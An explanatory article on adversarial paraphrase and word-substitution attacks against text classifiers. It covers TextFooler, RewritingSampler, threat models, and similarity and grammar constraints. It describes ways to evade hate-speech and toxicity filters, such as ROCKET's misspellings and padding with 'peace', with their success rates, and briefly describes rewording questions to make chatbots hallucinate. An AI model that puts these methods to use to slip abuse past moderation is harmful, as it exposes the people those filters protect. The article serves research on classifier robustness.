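# Sentence-level paraphrase attacks on text classifiers: semantic similarity and grammaticality as constraints on legitimate rewriting

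## Text classifiers and the attacks that try to fool them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A news site might use one to sort stories by topic. The headline "Japanese baseball players set to strike" belongs under Sport, though the word "strike" could lead a program to label it Business. A film-review classifier labels opinions as positive or negative, and should label "even better than the first one!" as positive. On a social network, a hate-speech classifier detects posts that attack people for belonging to a group. It should flag "people of that religion should be driven out of town" and let through "that religion's new temple opens in town on Sunday". Each of these programs computes a score for every label, usually a probability, and outputs the label with the highest score.

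Developers train a text classifier on thousands of texts that people have labelled, adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly match the human ones. This training doesn't guarantee that the classifier relies on the features a human reader would use. Someone who wants to get a hateful post past a classifier that filters such posts therefore has a reason to look for wording that readers still understand but the classifier mislabels.

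An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier errs although the correct label has not changed. The idea took hold in image recognition. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon after an unnoticeable change; the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints it from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their method works out, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the classifier's error, and then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction:

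η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the classifier's parameters, J the error, ε the size of the shift and η the resulting change to the image. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Such small shifts matter because they add up. In a simple linear classifier with n pixels and weights of average size m, the score moves by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

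With images, the correct label is hardly in doubt, because if nobody can see the change, the picture still shows a panda. In text, a reader can see any edit, since there is no value halfway between "film" and "films". *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a review that begins "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack". Changing "film" to "films" switched a classifier's prediction from negative to positive, though the edit does no harm to the meaning. Another of the paper's examples changes "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" in a Shakespeare sonnet, which does alter the meaning. The number of edits is a poor guide to whether meaning is preserved, since one word can reverse a sentence and a thorough rewording can leave its meaning intact. Any attack on text therefore needs a rule for which altered sentences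 are legitimate, and the rules in use rely on a few standard tools for measuring words and sentences.

### Word vectors and language models

A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word. The simplest kind comes from counting neighbours, on the theory that words with similar meanings turn up in similar company. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook, give counts from Wikipedia for three neighbours:

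| Word | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two of them. It is calculated by multiplying the vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A result of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. On these three columns, "digital" and "information" score about 0.996, while "cherry" and "information" score about 0.018. Only direction matters, so the score is unaffected by "information" having roughly twice the counts of "digital".

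Vectors in practical use typically have a few hundred entries, which a program learns from large amounts of text. Because opposites also appear in similar contexts, their vectors are often close together. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found that in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the nearest neighbour of "east" was "west", and "cheaper" was among the nearest neighbours of "expensive". An attack that looked for synonyms among these neighbours could easily reverse the meaning of a restaurant review. Their method, counter-fitting, uses lists of known synonyms and antonyms to pull synonyms' vectors together and push antonyms' vectors apart, while otherwise changing the original arrangement as little as possible. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly".

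A sentence encoder extends the idea from words to sentences by turning each sentence into one vector. The cosine between two such vectors serves as a score of semantic similarity, or how close the sentences are in meaning.

Grammar calls for a different tool, the language model, which assigns probabilities to words in context. A left-to-right language model predicts each word from the words before it. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", a good model gives "blue" or "clear" a fair probability and "refrigerator" almost none. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words in turn gives the probability of the whole sentence. Since that product shrinks as a sentence gets longer, researchers usually convert it into perplexity, the inverse probability averaged per word as a geometric mean:

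perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Lower perplexity means more predictable text. For example, a simple model that looks only one word back can be used to compute the perplexity of the sentence "i want english food". *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the probabilities, which come from questions people asked a restaurant-information system in Berkeley, California. "I" opens a sentence with probability 0.25, "want" follows "i" with 0.33, "english" follows "want" with 0.0011, and "food" follows "english" with 0.5. The product is about 0.000045, its inverse is about 22,000, and the fourth root of that inverse is the perplexity, 12.2. On average, predicting each word is about as uncertain as picking among twelve equally likely words.

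Swapping in "chinese" changes the last two probabilities to 0.0065 and 0.52, which lowers the perplexity to about 7.7. Both sentences are equally grammatical, and their perplexities differ only because of what people in Berkeley wanted for dinner. Perplexity measures predictability, which is only a stand-in for good grammar.

A masked language model predicts missing words from the words on both sides of the gap. The standard example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained at Google by hiding 15% of each text at random and having the model predict what was missing. For instance, "my dog is hairy" might become "my dog is ___". In "the man ___ to the store", the words after the gap make "went" likely and "slept" very unlikely. A left-to-right model has to predict the missing word before it reaches them.

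BERT's vocabulary consists of about 30,000 word-pieces, which are either common whole words or fragments that combine to form other words. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash marks show that the second piece continues a word. An attack that uses BERT to propose replacements may therefore replace fragments, and has to make sure that the pieces still form words.

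### The classifiers and the datasets

BERT is also the basis of most of the classifiers that researchers were attacking around 2020. To turn it into a classifier, Devlin and colleagues add one output layer and continue training the entire model on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. This takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors for any result in their paper. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked fine-tuned BERT alongside older convolutional and recurrent networks. Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni (2020), in *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling*, used a fine-tuned BERT as the victim, or classifier under attack, on all six of their datasets.

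The high attack success rates reported in 2020 are evidence about the classifiers of that time and may not hold for newer models. BERT-like models are still strong baselines for text classification, including the detection of harmful posts, according to *Evasion Attacks* (2026). But the field has moved on to large language models, and *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses them both to write the adversarial text and as the targets. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a set of attacks on a newer decision model named Jev, reports that classic edits to a text's form, including synonym swaps, have little effect on that model.

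The same six datasets recur throughout this literature. The sizes and average lengths below are the ones that Jin and colleagues give.

| Dataset | Task | Labels | Training / test texts | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | News topic | World, Sports, Business, Science/Technology | 120,000 / 7,600 | 43 |
| MR | Film reviews, single sentences | positive, negative | 9,000 / 1,000 | 20 |
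| Yelp | Business reviews | positive, negative | 560,000 / 38,000 | 152 |
| IMDB | Film reviews, full length | positive, negative | 25,000 / 25,000 | 215 |
| SNLI | Sentence pairs from image captions | entailment, neutral, contradiction | 570,000 / 3,000 | 8 |
| MNLI | Sentence pairs from many genres | entailment, neutral, contradiction | 433,000 / 10,000 | 11 |

Papers don't always use identical splits: Xu and colleagues list 160,000 training reviews for Yelp and 10,000 test pairs for SNLI.

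The last two datasets are for a task called natural language inference. The classifier receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The attacker usually rewrites the hypothesis, and even a small change in wording can change the correct label. Jin and colleagues give the premise "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis "a kid is running", which follows from it. If an attack changes "kid" to "girl", the correct label becomes neutral, so a classifier that changes its answer to neutral is correct.

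### Access and scoring

An attacker's options depend on their access to the classifier. With white-box access, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, as the panda attack requires. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit text and see the output. The output usually includes a confidence score for each label, and attacks guided by those scores would not work against a service that returned only the label.

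Attack success rate and after-attack accuracy are both common measures of an attack's success, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of the 1,000 reviews in a test set, an accuracy of 90%, and an attacker finds adversarial examples for 720 of those 900. The attack success rate is 720 out of 900, or 80%. The after-attack accuracy, which is lower for stronger attacks, is the classifier's accuracy once every successful adversarial example has replaced its original. The classifier still labels 180 of the 1,000 reviews correctly, so its after-attack accuracy is 18%.

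After-attack accuracy equals starting accuracy times one minus the attack's success rate, so a classifier that starts at 90% and faces an attack with an 80% success rate ends at 90% × (1 − 0.80) = 18%. A classifier that starts at 60% would end at 12% under the same success rate, so after-attack accuracies are only comparable between classifiers with similar starting accuracy. Both measures also depend on which altered sentences the experimenter counts, and a more permissive rule makes any attack look stronger.

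### TextFooler, the word-level yardstick

Most later work compares itself with TextFooler, the black-box attack that Jin and colleagues introduced. It is a word-level attack, meaning that it changes single words and leaves the structure of the sentence alone. It proceeds as follows:

1. Delete each word of the sentence in turn and query the classifier again. A word's importance is the drop in the correct label's score when the word is missing. If the deletion flips the label, add the rise in the new label's score. Rank the words by importance and set aside function words such as "the" and "when".
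2. For the top-ranked word, collect up to 50 of its nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors, keeping those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. (Morris and colleagues, who later re-ran the attack, give this threshold as 0.5.)
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and compare the result with the original, using Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. Discard candidates whose sentence similarity falls below a threshold.
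5. Query the classifier with the survivors. If any of them flips the label, choose the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the score of the correct label the most, and go back to step 2 with the next word.

If the words run out before the label flips, the attack has failed on that sentence.

In one successful attack, TextFooler altered the negative review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." It replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed a recurrent network's classification to positive. Against BERT on the MR reviews, TextFooler cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing 16.7% of the words, or about three words in a 20-word sentence. It needed 166 queries per review on average.

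The ranking step accounts for much of the attack's effect. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%. Removing the similarity check made the attack stronger, lowering accuracy to 6.2%, but the altered texts strayed further from the originals in meaning.

The filters let some bad swaps through. Jin and colleagues give the example "One man shows the ransom money to the other", in which TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify", a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. Human judges have since disputed how often TextFooler's output preserves the original meaning.

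Even with perfect synonyms, the method could produce only a small share of the possible rewordings of a sentence. Xu and colleagues give an example from AG News, "Turkey is put on track for EU membership", which a classifier correctly labeled World. Their program, RewritingSampler, turned the passive sentence into an active one, "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership", and the classifier labeled it Business. The rewrite adds the word "full", but a reader would still label both versions World.

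Four words differ when the two sentences are compared position by position: "Turkey" becomes "EU", "is" becomes "puts", "put" becomes "Turkey", and "EU" becomes "full". None of these pairs are synonyms, so TextFooler would never propose them. It would also skip "is" as a function word, and its part-of-speech filter would reject "Turkey" as a replacement for the verb "put". It could not reach the paraphrase by changing one word at a time either, because the first step would produce "EU is put on track for EU membership", which no longer mentions Turkey.

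## What makes a rewritten sentence legitimate

The reworded headline about Turkey counts as an adversarial example only if the classifier was wrong to change its answer. The case against the classifier goes like this:

1. The original headline belongs under World.
2. The rewrite means the same as the original.
3. Sentences that mean the same have the same correct label.
4. So the rewrite belongs under World.
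5. The classifier labelled the rewrite Business.
6. So the classifier made an error.

Researchers take the original sentence's label from the dataset and get the rewritten sentence's label by running the classifier. Someone could still dispute that the rewrite kept the meaning, or that keeping the meaning keeps the label. If either claim is false, the classifier's new label may be correct. Michel, Li and colleagues make this point about machine translation in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. Without a requirement to preserve meaning, changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" would count as a successful attack even if the program translated both sentences perfectly.

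### Does keeping the meaning keep the label?

A rewrite that preserves a text's meaning does not always preserve its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. This can happen whenever the label depends on a text's wording or author. For example, *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) includes a dataset of product reviews, some written by people and some generated by computer. If a program paraphrased one of the human reviews without changing its meaning, the result would arguably belong with the computer-generated ones.

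News topic, sentiment and entailment depend on what a text says, so on the six standard datasets it is fairly safe to assume that a rewrite with strictly the same meaning keeps the same label. But attacks accept any rewrite whose similarity score is above a threshold, which shows at best that the two meanings are close, and sentences with close meanings can deserve different labels. In the entailment example, changing "kid" to "girl" was enough to change the correct label. Requiring strictly the same meaning would make the assumption nearly true, but it would exclude most rewrites.

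*Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) makes label preservation a separate requirement for text, along with fluency. (The lead author is Ying Xu of IBM, not the Lei Xu behind RewritingSampler.) Resemblance to the original isn't enough, because changing "good" to "tolerable" can reverse the sentiment. Without the label requirement, an attacker could trivially defeat a sentiment classifier by replacing "amazing" with "awful". In the paper's tests with human judges, the attacks did partly "cheat" by flipping the sentiment of the review.

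Keeping the meaning isn't strictly necessary either. RewritingSampler rewrote a report of the Eagles' 34–31 win over the Cleveland Browns as a muddled version in which a team "routs the Eagles", and the classifier changed its label from Sport to World. The rewrite gets the result wrong, but any reader would still label it Sport, so the classifier did err, and a strict test of meaning would exclude this error.

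It would also exclude the opposite error, which *Generating Content-Preserving and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) studies. In this case, the attacker reverses the meaning of a text while keeping its content similar, and the classifier's prediction wrongly stays the same.

### Grammar and the other constraints

Grammar doesn't appear in the six-step argument. "Turkey are put on track for EU membership" is ungrammatical, but it belongs under World as clearly as the original does. Attackers still try to preserve grammar, for a few separate reasons.

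One reason to require rewritten sentences to be grammatical is that bad grammar can destroy meaning. A sentence too garbled to understand has no correct label, so the classifier can't get it wrong. The requirement uses grammar as indirect evidence about meaning.

Some attackers also need good grammar for their own purposes. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a plagiarism checker, who still has to hand in a readable paper. Ungrammatical attacks also risk detection, because readers and grammar-checking software easily spot invalid words and syntax errors, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019). The survey accepts such errors only when the purpose is to make the classifier more robust.

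Morris and colleagues sort the conditions an attack's output must meet into four kinds, and illustrate each with a rewrite of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

| Constraint | What it requires | A version that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | The changes add no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
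| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The text appears unmodified | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

A common measure of overlap is Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Limiting this distance makes sense for attacks that misspell words but not much sense for paraphrases, and Morris and colleagues don't expect paraphrase attacks to meet such a limit.

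Non-suspicion depends on context. "Gonna" is suspicious in a sonnet supposedly written before 1806, the year of the word's first recorded use. A sentence that would pass in a small child's homework might look odd in an academic paper.

Of these constraints, only semantics supports the claim that the label is unchanged. The others describe what a particular attacker can get away with.

### Three threat models

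To run an experiment, researchers must turn such conditions into a rule a computer can apply. A threat model defines which altered sentences an attacker may use for a given original and what the attacker may know. Jin and colleagues use the term only for the attacker's knowledge and state their condition on sentences elsewhere. Xu and colleagues, the MIT group, compare two existing threat models with one of their own. In the formulas below, x is the original sentence, u is the rewrite, and cos is cosine similarity.

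**Word substitution.** The attacker may replace at most k words, each with a similar word:

Δₖ(x) = { u : uᵢ ≠ xᵢ in at most k positions, and cos(E(xᵢ), E(uᵢ)) ≥ ε for every i }

E gives a word's vector, and ε is the lowest similarity allowed. Xu and colleagues credit this model to *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), though the original has no cap k. In the original, each position in the sentence has its own list of permitted words, and the attacker can change every position at once. The lists are based on an earlier attack, which took a word's eight nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors and dropped any that made the text much less probable under a language model. Even with such short lists, the median IMDB review has 10³¹ permitted versions.

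The earlier attack recomputed its lists of allowed substitutes after every swap, so one swap could permit or forbid the next. Jia and colleagues needed a set of permitted versions that depends only on the original text, because they wanted to prove that a classifier gets every version in the set right.

**Sentence-encoder threshold.** The attacker may use any sentence whose vector is close enough to the original's:

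Δ_sim(x) = { u : cos(H(x), H(u)) ≥ ε }

TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to compute a score that Jin and colleagues call an approximation of semantic similarity. They describe comparing each candidate with the original sentence, but their pseudocode compares it with the partly altered sentence from the previous step. Under the pseudocode, each small change could pass the check while the final sentence's similarity to the original falls well below the threshold.

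**Sentence-level model.** Xu and colleagues use one condition for grammar and another for meaning:

Δ(x) = { u : ppl(u) ≤ λ · ppl(x), and cos(R(u), R(x)) ≥ ε }

In this constraint, ppl is perplexity under GPT-2, a left-to-right language model from OpenAI. R(x) is the sum of the GloVe vectors of the words in x, excluding stop words such as "is" and "for". The number λ sets how much less predictable the rewrite may be than the original. With λ = 2, the rewrite's words may be as little as half as probable, on geometric average, as the original's. Because this limit is relative to the original, a clumsy original permits a clumsy rewrite.

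The stricter of the two main settings is λ = 2 with ε = 0.95, and the looser is λ = 5 with ε = 0.90. For the entailment datasets, ε is lowered to 0.90 and 0.80 because TextFooler's sentences score lower there. Those lower thresholds were therefore fitted to an existing attack's output rather than to what readers would accept.

They object to the encoder threshold because a neural network makes a threat model hard to analyse. Their own threat model only partly avoids this problem, since it uses GPT-2, which is also a neural network. But its similarity condition is simple enough to work out by hand, and the two conditions can vary independently.

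The Turkey example shows how differently the three models behave. The original is "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" and the rewrite is "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership".

The rewrite fails under word substitution because the new words don't resemble the ones they replace, which is also why TextFooler couldn't produce it. No choice of k fixes this. The formula also compares words position by position, so adding one word at the start of a sentence would misalign every word after it.

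The encoder threshold does not in itself rule out a new word order. Whether the rewrite passes depends on its score, which can only be found by running the encoder.

Most of the sentence-level model's comparison can be worked out by hand. Dropping "is", "on" and "for" as stop words leaves five words in the original (Turkey, put, track, EU, membership) and six in the rewrite (EU, puts, Turkey, track, full, membership). "Put" and "puts" have similar vectors, so the two sums of word vectors differ almost only by the vector for "full".

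We can roughly estimate the sentences' cosine by treating "put" and "puts" as identical and giving all the word vectors the same length. If the vectors of different words were at right angles, the sentences' cosine would be √(5/6), or about 0.91, which passes the looser setting and fails the stricter one. Real word vectors usually overlap somewhat, and if every pair of different words had a cosine of 0.3, the sentences' cosine would be about 0.97 and the rewrite would pass both settings. The rewrite probably also meets the perplexity condition, since both sentences are ordinary headline English, although Xu and colleagues give no scores for this pair.

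The model accepts the paraphrase because a sum ignores word order. For the same reason, "Turkey puts EU on track for full membership" would get the same similarity score as the correct rewrite.

### A better search or a looser rule

The rule for which rewrites count as legitimate can matter more than the choice of attack. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on AG News to 12.5%. Xu and colleagues ran TextFooler on their own BERT classifier and discarded every rewritten sentence outside their threat model. Accuracy after the attack was 66.7% under the looser setting and 84.0% under the stricter one. The two classifiers aren't identical, but most of the gap must come from the difference in what counts as a successful attack.

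An attack consists of a search method, which looks for sentences that fool the classifier, and constraints, which limit the sentences allowed. Morris and colleagues argue that researchers should test the two separately, since a new attack may succeed more often only because its constraints are looser. Their example is TextFooler's reported advantage over GeneticAttack, an earlier synonym-swapping attack. GeneticAttack keeps a population of altered sentences and combines the most promising ones, whereas TextFooler works on a single sentence. But TextFooler also had looser constraints, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between swapped words, compared with 0.75 for GeneticAttack.

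To separate the effects, they ran both search methods against BERT on 1,000 film reviews from MR, once with TextFooler's own constraints on both methods and once with much stricter constraints they had tuned to human judgements.

| Search method | Success, TextFooler's constraints | Success, strict constraints | Queries per review, strict constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 10.6% | 27 |
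| GeneticAttack's | 95.0% | 12.0% | 4,432 |

GeneticAttack's search was slightly better than TextFooler's but needed far more queries. Switching search methods changed the success rate by at most four percentage points, while switching constraints changed it by more than 80. TextFooler's reported advantage came from its lenient constraints.

Xu and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by applying the same filter to the output of TextFooler and RewritingSampler. The comparison still isn't quite neutral, because RewritingSampler steers towards sentences whose sum of GloVe vectors is similar to the original's, which is what the filter measures, while TextFooler uses other scores. This may not have helped RewritingSampler much in practice, since TextFooler's sentences had the higher GloVe similarity on AG News, where swapping a few synonyms hardly changed the sum.

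### Must the changes be imperceptible?

How strict the constraints should be depends partly on the purpose of the attack. Much of the literature borrowed the idea from image recognition that an adversarial change should be imperceptible. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains that an imperceptible change in text has come to mean either one that readers are likely to miss, such as a small typo, or one that preserves the meaning.

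In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers need their changes to be imperceptible. They distinguished five sets of rules an attacker might face and looked for a realistic scenario for each.

| What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|
| A given input with undetectable changes | No compelling case found |
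| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks like a real input | Getting past face recognition while guards watch for suspicious behaviour |
| Anything that delivers the required content | Email spam, malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Some attackers don't need to hide their changes. People watching a pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side and don't mind if the picture is oddly cropped. Morris and colleagues give a textual equivalent, the illegally shared PDF, whose readers know it has been altered and don't care. Spammers have even more freedom because they can write a new email from scratch, with no original text whose meaning they have to preserve.

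Chen and colleagues take this argument furthest for text. Someone posting abuse wants to get past the filter and be understood, but has no reason to hide the changes. The researchers therefore give first priority to fooling the detector, preserving the harmful message and using few queries, and treat small changes and good grammar as secondary. Preserving the message is a narrower requirement than preserving the meaning, because only the abuse in a toxic post has to survive.

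ROCKET, a program built to imitate such attackers, splits or misspells words and adds distracting ones. For toxic posts, it appends the word "peace" 180 times. In a comparison with TextFooler and other attacks on BERT, each attack could see only the classifier's decisions, not its confidence scores. On a dataset of hateful tweets, TextFooler succeeded 10.4% of the time and ROCKET 72.4%. Human judges rated how well the abuse survived in toxic posts on a scale from 0 to 2, giving TextFooler an average of 0.87 and ROCKET 1.98. But ROCKET's average edit distance on the tweets was 1,083 characters, against 11 for TextFooler, so requiring a minimum overlap with the original text would have rejected the attack that best preserved the message.

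Some replies to this argument come from its own proponents. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent, and that small changes matter when the altered texts will be used as training data. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer and is easier to deny, though they see this as an advantage and not a requirement. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow, who also worked on the panda example, added a note to the paper defending the study of tiny changes as basic research that may later have implications for security.

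Other researchers have kept the requirement that people should not easily notice an attack. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), published after Chen and colleagues' critique, still calls it necessary.

The critics are persuasive about security, since a moderation filter that withstands only subtle attacks is little use against people who don't try to be subtle. But Chen and colleagues note that adversarial examples can also be used to test a classifier on varied input, explain its decisions, and improve its training. RewritingSampler is mainly suited to these other uses. Xu and colleagues present it as the text equivalent of cropping and rotating training images, and for that purpose it is reasonable to require fluent sentences that keep their meaning. Anyone with a chatbot can now ask for a paraphrase, although in 2022 Chen and colleagues could reasonably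 consider paraphrase attacks unlikely in practice because they require a paraphrasing model.

### The judgement and its stand-in

All of these constraints, apart from overlap, concern how a person would read the text. The computer applies something else.

| What researchers want to know | Question for human judges | Computed stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Is the label the same? | Which label does this text deserve? | None |
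| Is the meaning the same? | Do the changes preserve the meaning? | Cosine between word or sentence vectors |
| Is the grammar intact? | Did the changes introduce errors? | Grammar checker, perplexity |
| Does the text look unaltered? | Is this real or computer-altered? | A model trained to spot altered text |

No automatic measure replaces the check on whether a text has kept its label because, as *Elephant in the Room* argues, that is inherently a human decision. A program that judged labels would itself be a text classifier and would make its own errors.

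Researchers use computed measures in place of human judges, who are slow and expensive. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the usual compromise of choosing a computable distance between the original and altered text and keeping it below a limit. Michel and colleagues recommend defining an adversarial example separately from the method of measuring it, so that a better measure can replace a worse one. Their standard is human judgement on a scale from 0 (unrelated or meaningless sentences) to 5 (two well-formed sentences with essentially the same meaning). The three threat models above instead define the permitted sentences by the computed score, so a rewrite that passes is legitimate by definition, whatever a reader would think of it.

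Even a fairly good similarity check can give misleading results, because an attack keeps only the rewrites on which the classifier changes its answer. Suppose 1,000 rewrites of positive reviews pass the check, but 100 of them have become negative. If the classifier is right 90% of the time on both kinds, it wrongly labels 90 of the 900 positive rewrites as negative and correctly labels 90 of the 100 negative ones. The experimenter counts all 180 as successful attacks, although the classifier was right about half of them.

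With a more accurate classifier, a larger proportion of the "successful attacks" are actually correct answers. At 98% accuracy there would be 18 real errors and 98 correct answers, so about 84% of the "successful attacks" would be sentences whose meaning had changed, which the classifier correctly classified and the filter failed to remove.

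## Semantic similarity: measuring whether meaning survived

If a similarity check wrongly passes one rewrite in ten, sentences whose meaning has changed can make up half or more of an attack's apparent successes. How often a check goes wrong depends on the similarity score it uses, and researchers have used several kinds that don't all measure the same thing.

### Identity, similarity and relatedness

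Two sentences have identical meanings if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. Similarity is a matter of degree. Relatedness requires only a common subject, so a rave review and a scathing review of the same film are closely related. The scale Michel and colleagues gave their human judges runs from equivalence to mere relatedness. A pair gets 4 or 5 if the meanings are essentially equal, 3 if only details differ, 2 if some key information differs, and 1 if the sentences share a topic but not a meaning.

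Few interesting rewrites pass a strict test of identity. The standard example of sentence-level rewriting turns the headline "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" into "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership". The rewrite entails that Turkey is on track for membership, but the original doesn't entail the rewrite, because it doesn't specify who put Turkey on track or whether the membership would be full. The pair would probably get a 3.

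How closely a paraphrase must match the original's meaning depends on the classifier's task. For news topics, it is nearly enough that the two texts are related. The muddled report of the Eagles game got the result wrong but still belonged under Sport. For sentiment, relatedness is almost useless as a test, because opposite opinions of the same film are closely related. Entailment requires the closest match, since a change as small as "kid" to "girl" can alter the correct label.

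| Score | What it compares | What it mostly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of GloVe vectors | The totals of the two sentences' word vectors | Relatedness |
| Counter-fitted vectors | One word and its replacement | Similarity of single words |
| Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) | One learned vector per sentence | Similarity mixed with relatedness |
| BERTScore | Each word and its closest match in the other sentence | Similarity of wording in context |
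| Language-model judge | Both sentences, read together | Identity, if the instructions ask for it |

### How the scores work

Xu and colleagues chose sums of GloVe vectors because they are simple and earlier work had found averaged GloVe vectors competitive at representing sentences. Sums and averages give the same cosine, since dividing a vector by the number of words doesn't change its direction. But Mrkšić and colleagues point out that such vectors blur the distinction between similarity and mere association.

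Counter-fitting, their remedy, adjusts the vectors to reduce three penalties. With d as one minus the cosine between two words, the penalties are:

- for each listed pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which disappears once the vectors are at right angles
- for each listed pair of synonyms, d, which disappears only when the vectors point the same way
- for each pair of words that started out as close neighbours, any increase in d

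Mrkšić and colleagues tested the result on SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people had ranked by similarity alone. The rank correlation between GloVe and the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58, compared with 0.78 for an average human annotator. The method relies on its word lists, which held 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. It can also help pairs that aren't listed, but with another set of starting vectors, "bride" and "groom" still stayed too close, as did "dinner" and "breakfast".

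TextFooler can use counter-fitted vectors because each new word replaces a particular old one. A rewrite that changes the structure of a sentence has no such word pairs to compare, so similarity has to be scored between whole sentences.

USE, the encoder in TextFooler's sentence check, comes in two versions. One is a transformer, the type of network behind BERT. *Are Classes Clusters?* (2021) explains that the other is faster but less accurate, and that it averages vectors for single words and pairs of adjacent words, then passes the average through a simple network. This faster version can detect a new word order only through the word pairs. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" share every pair except one, which is "dog bit" in the first and "man bit" in the second.

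*Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018) doesn't use the plain cosine for similarity but converts it to an angle:

similarity = 1 − arccos(cosine) / π

A cosine of 0.878 becomes 0.841 on this scale, so thresholds from different papers are comparable only if both papers use the same one.

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Weinberger and colleagues, 2019) replaced the single sentence vector with word-by-word matching. BERT gives every word a vector that depends on its context. BERTScore pairs each word of the rewrite with the word of the original that has the most similar vector, and averages the cosines of these pairs to get the precision, P. Matching in the other direction, from original to rewrite, gives the recall, R. The final score is 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both P and R are high.

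A language model can also judge equivalence directly. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, reworded users' questions to make chatbots give answers that the supplied documents didn't support. They counted a rewording as equivalent only if a language model judged that each version entailed the other. Some of their attacks generated thousands of candidates, too many to check with a language model, so they used a cosine threshold during the search and applied the stricter test at the end.

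### Word order

Adding word vectors discards word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same sum, so their similarity is exactly 1, and no threshold can reject one as a paraphrase of the other. BERTScore has a milder form of this problem, because every word in one sentence also appears in the other and only the effect of context on the vectors keeps the score below 1.

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, measured how often reordering a sentence changes its meaning. Their program swapped words and phrases within questions from the website Quora and sentences from Wikipedia, and kept only results to which a language model assigned about the same probability as the original. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?" Annotators corrected small grammatical errors, and then five people judged whether the two sentences in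 each pair were paraphrases. The majority said no for 67% of the Quora pairs and 88% of the Wikipedia pairs. A sum of word vectors ignores word order, so it would score practically all of these pairs at 1.

The researchers then tested models that classify whether two sentences are paraphrases. The word-based model used the cosine similarity between simple sentence vectors, while BERT processed both sentences together.

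| Model | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS pairs from Quora | Same PAWS pairs, after training on PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

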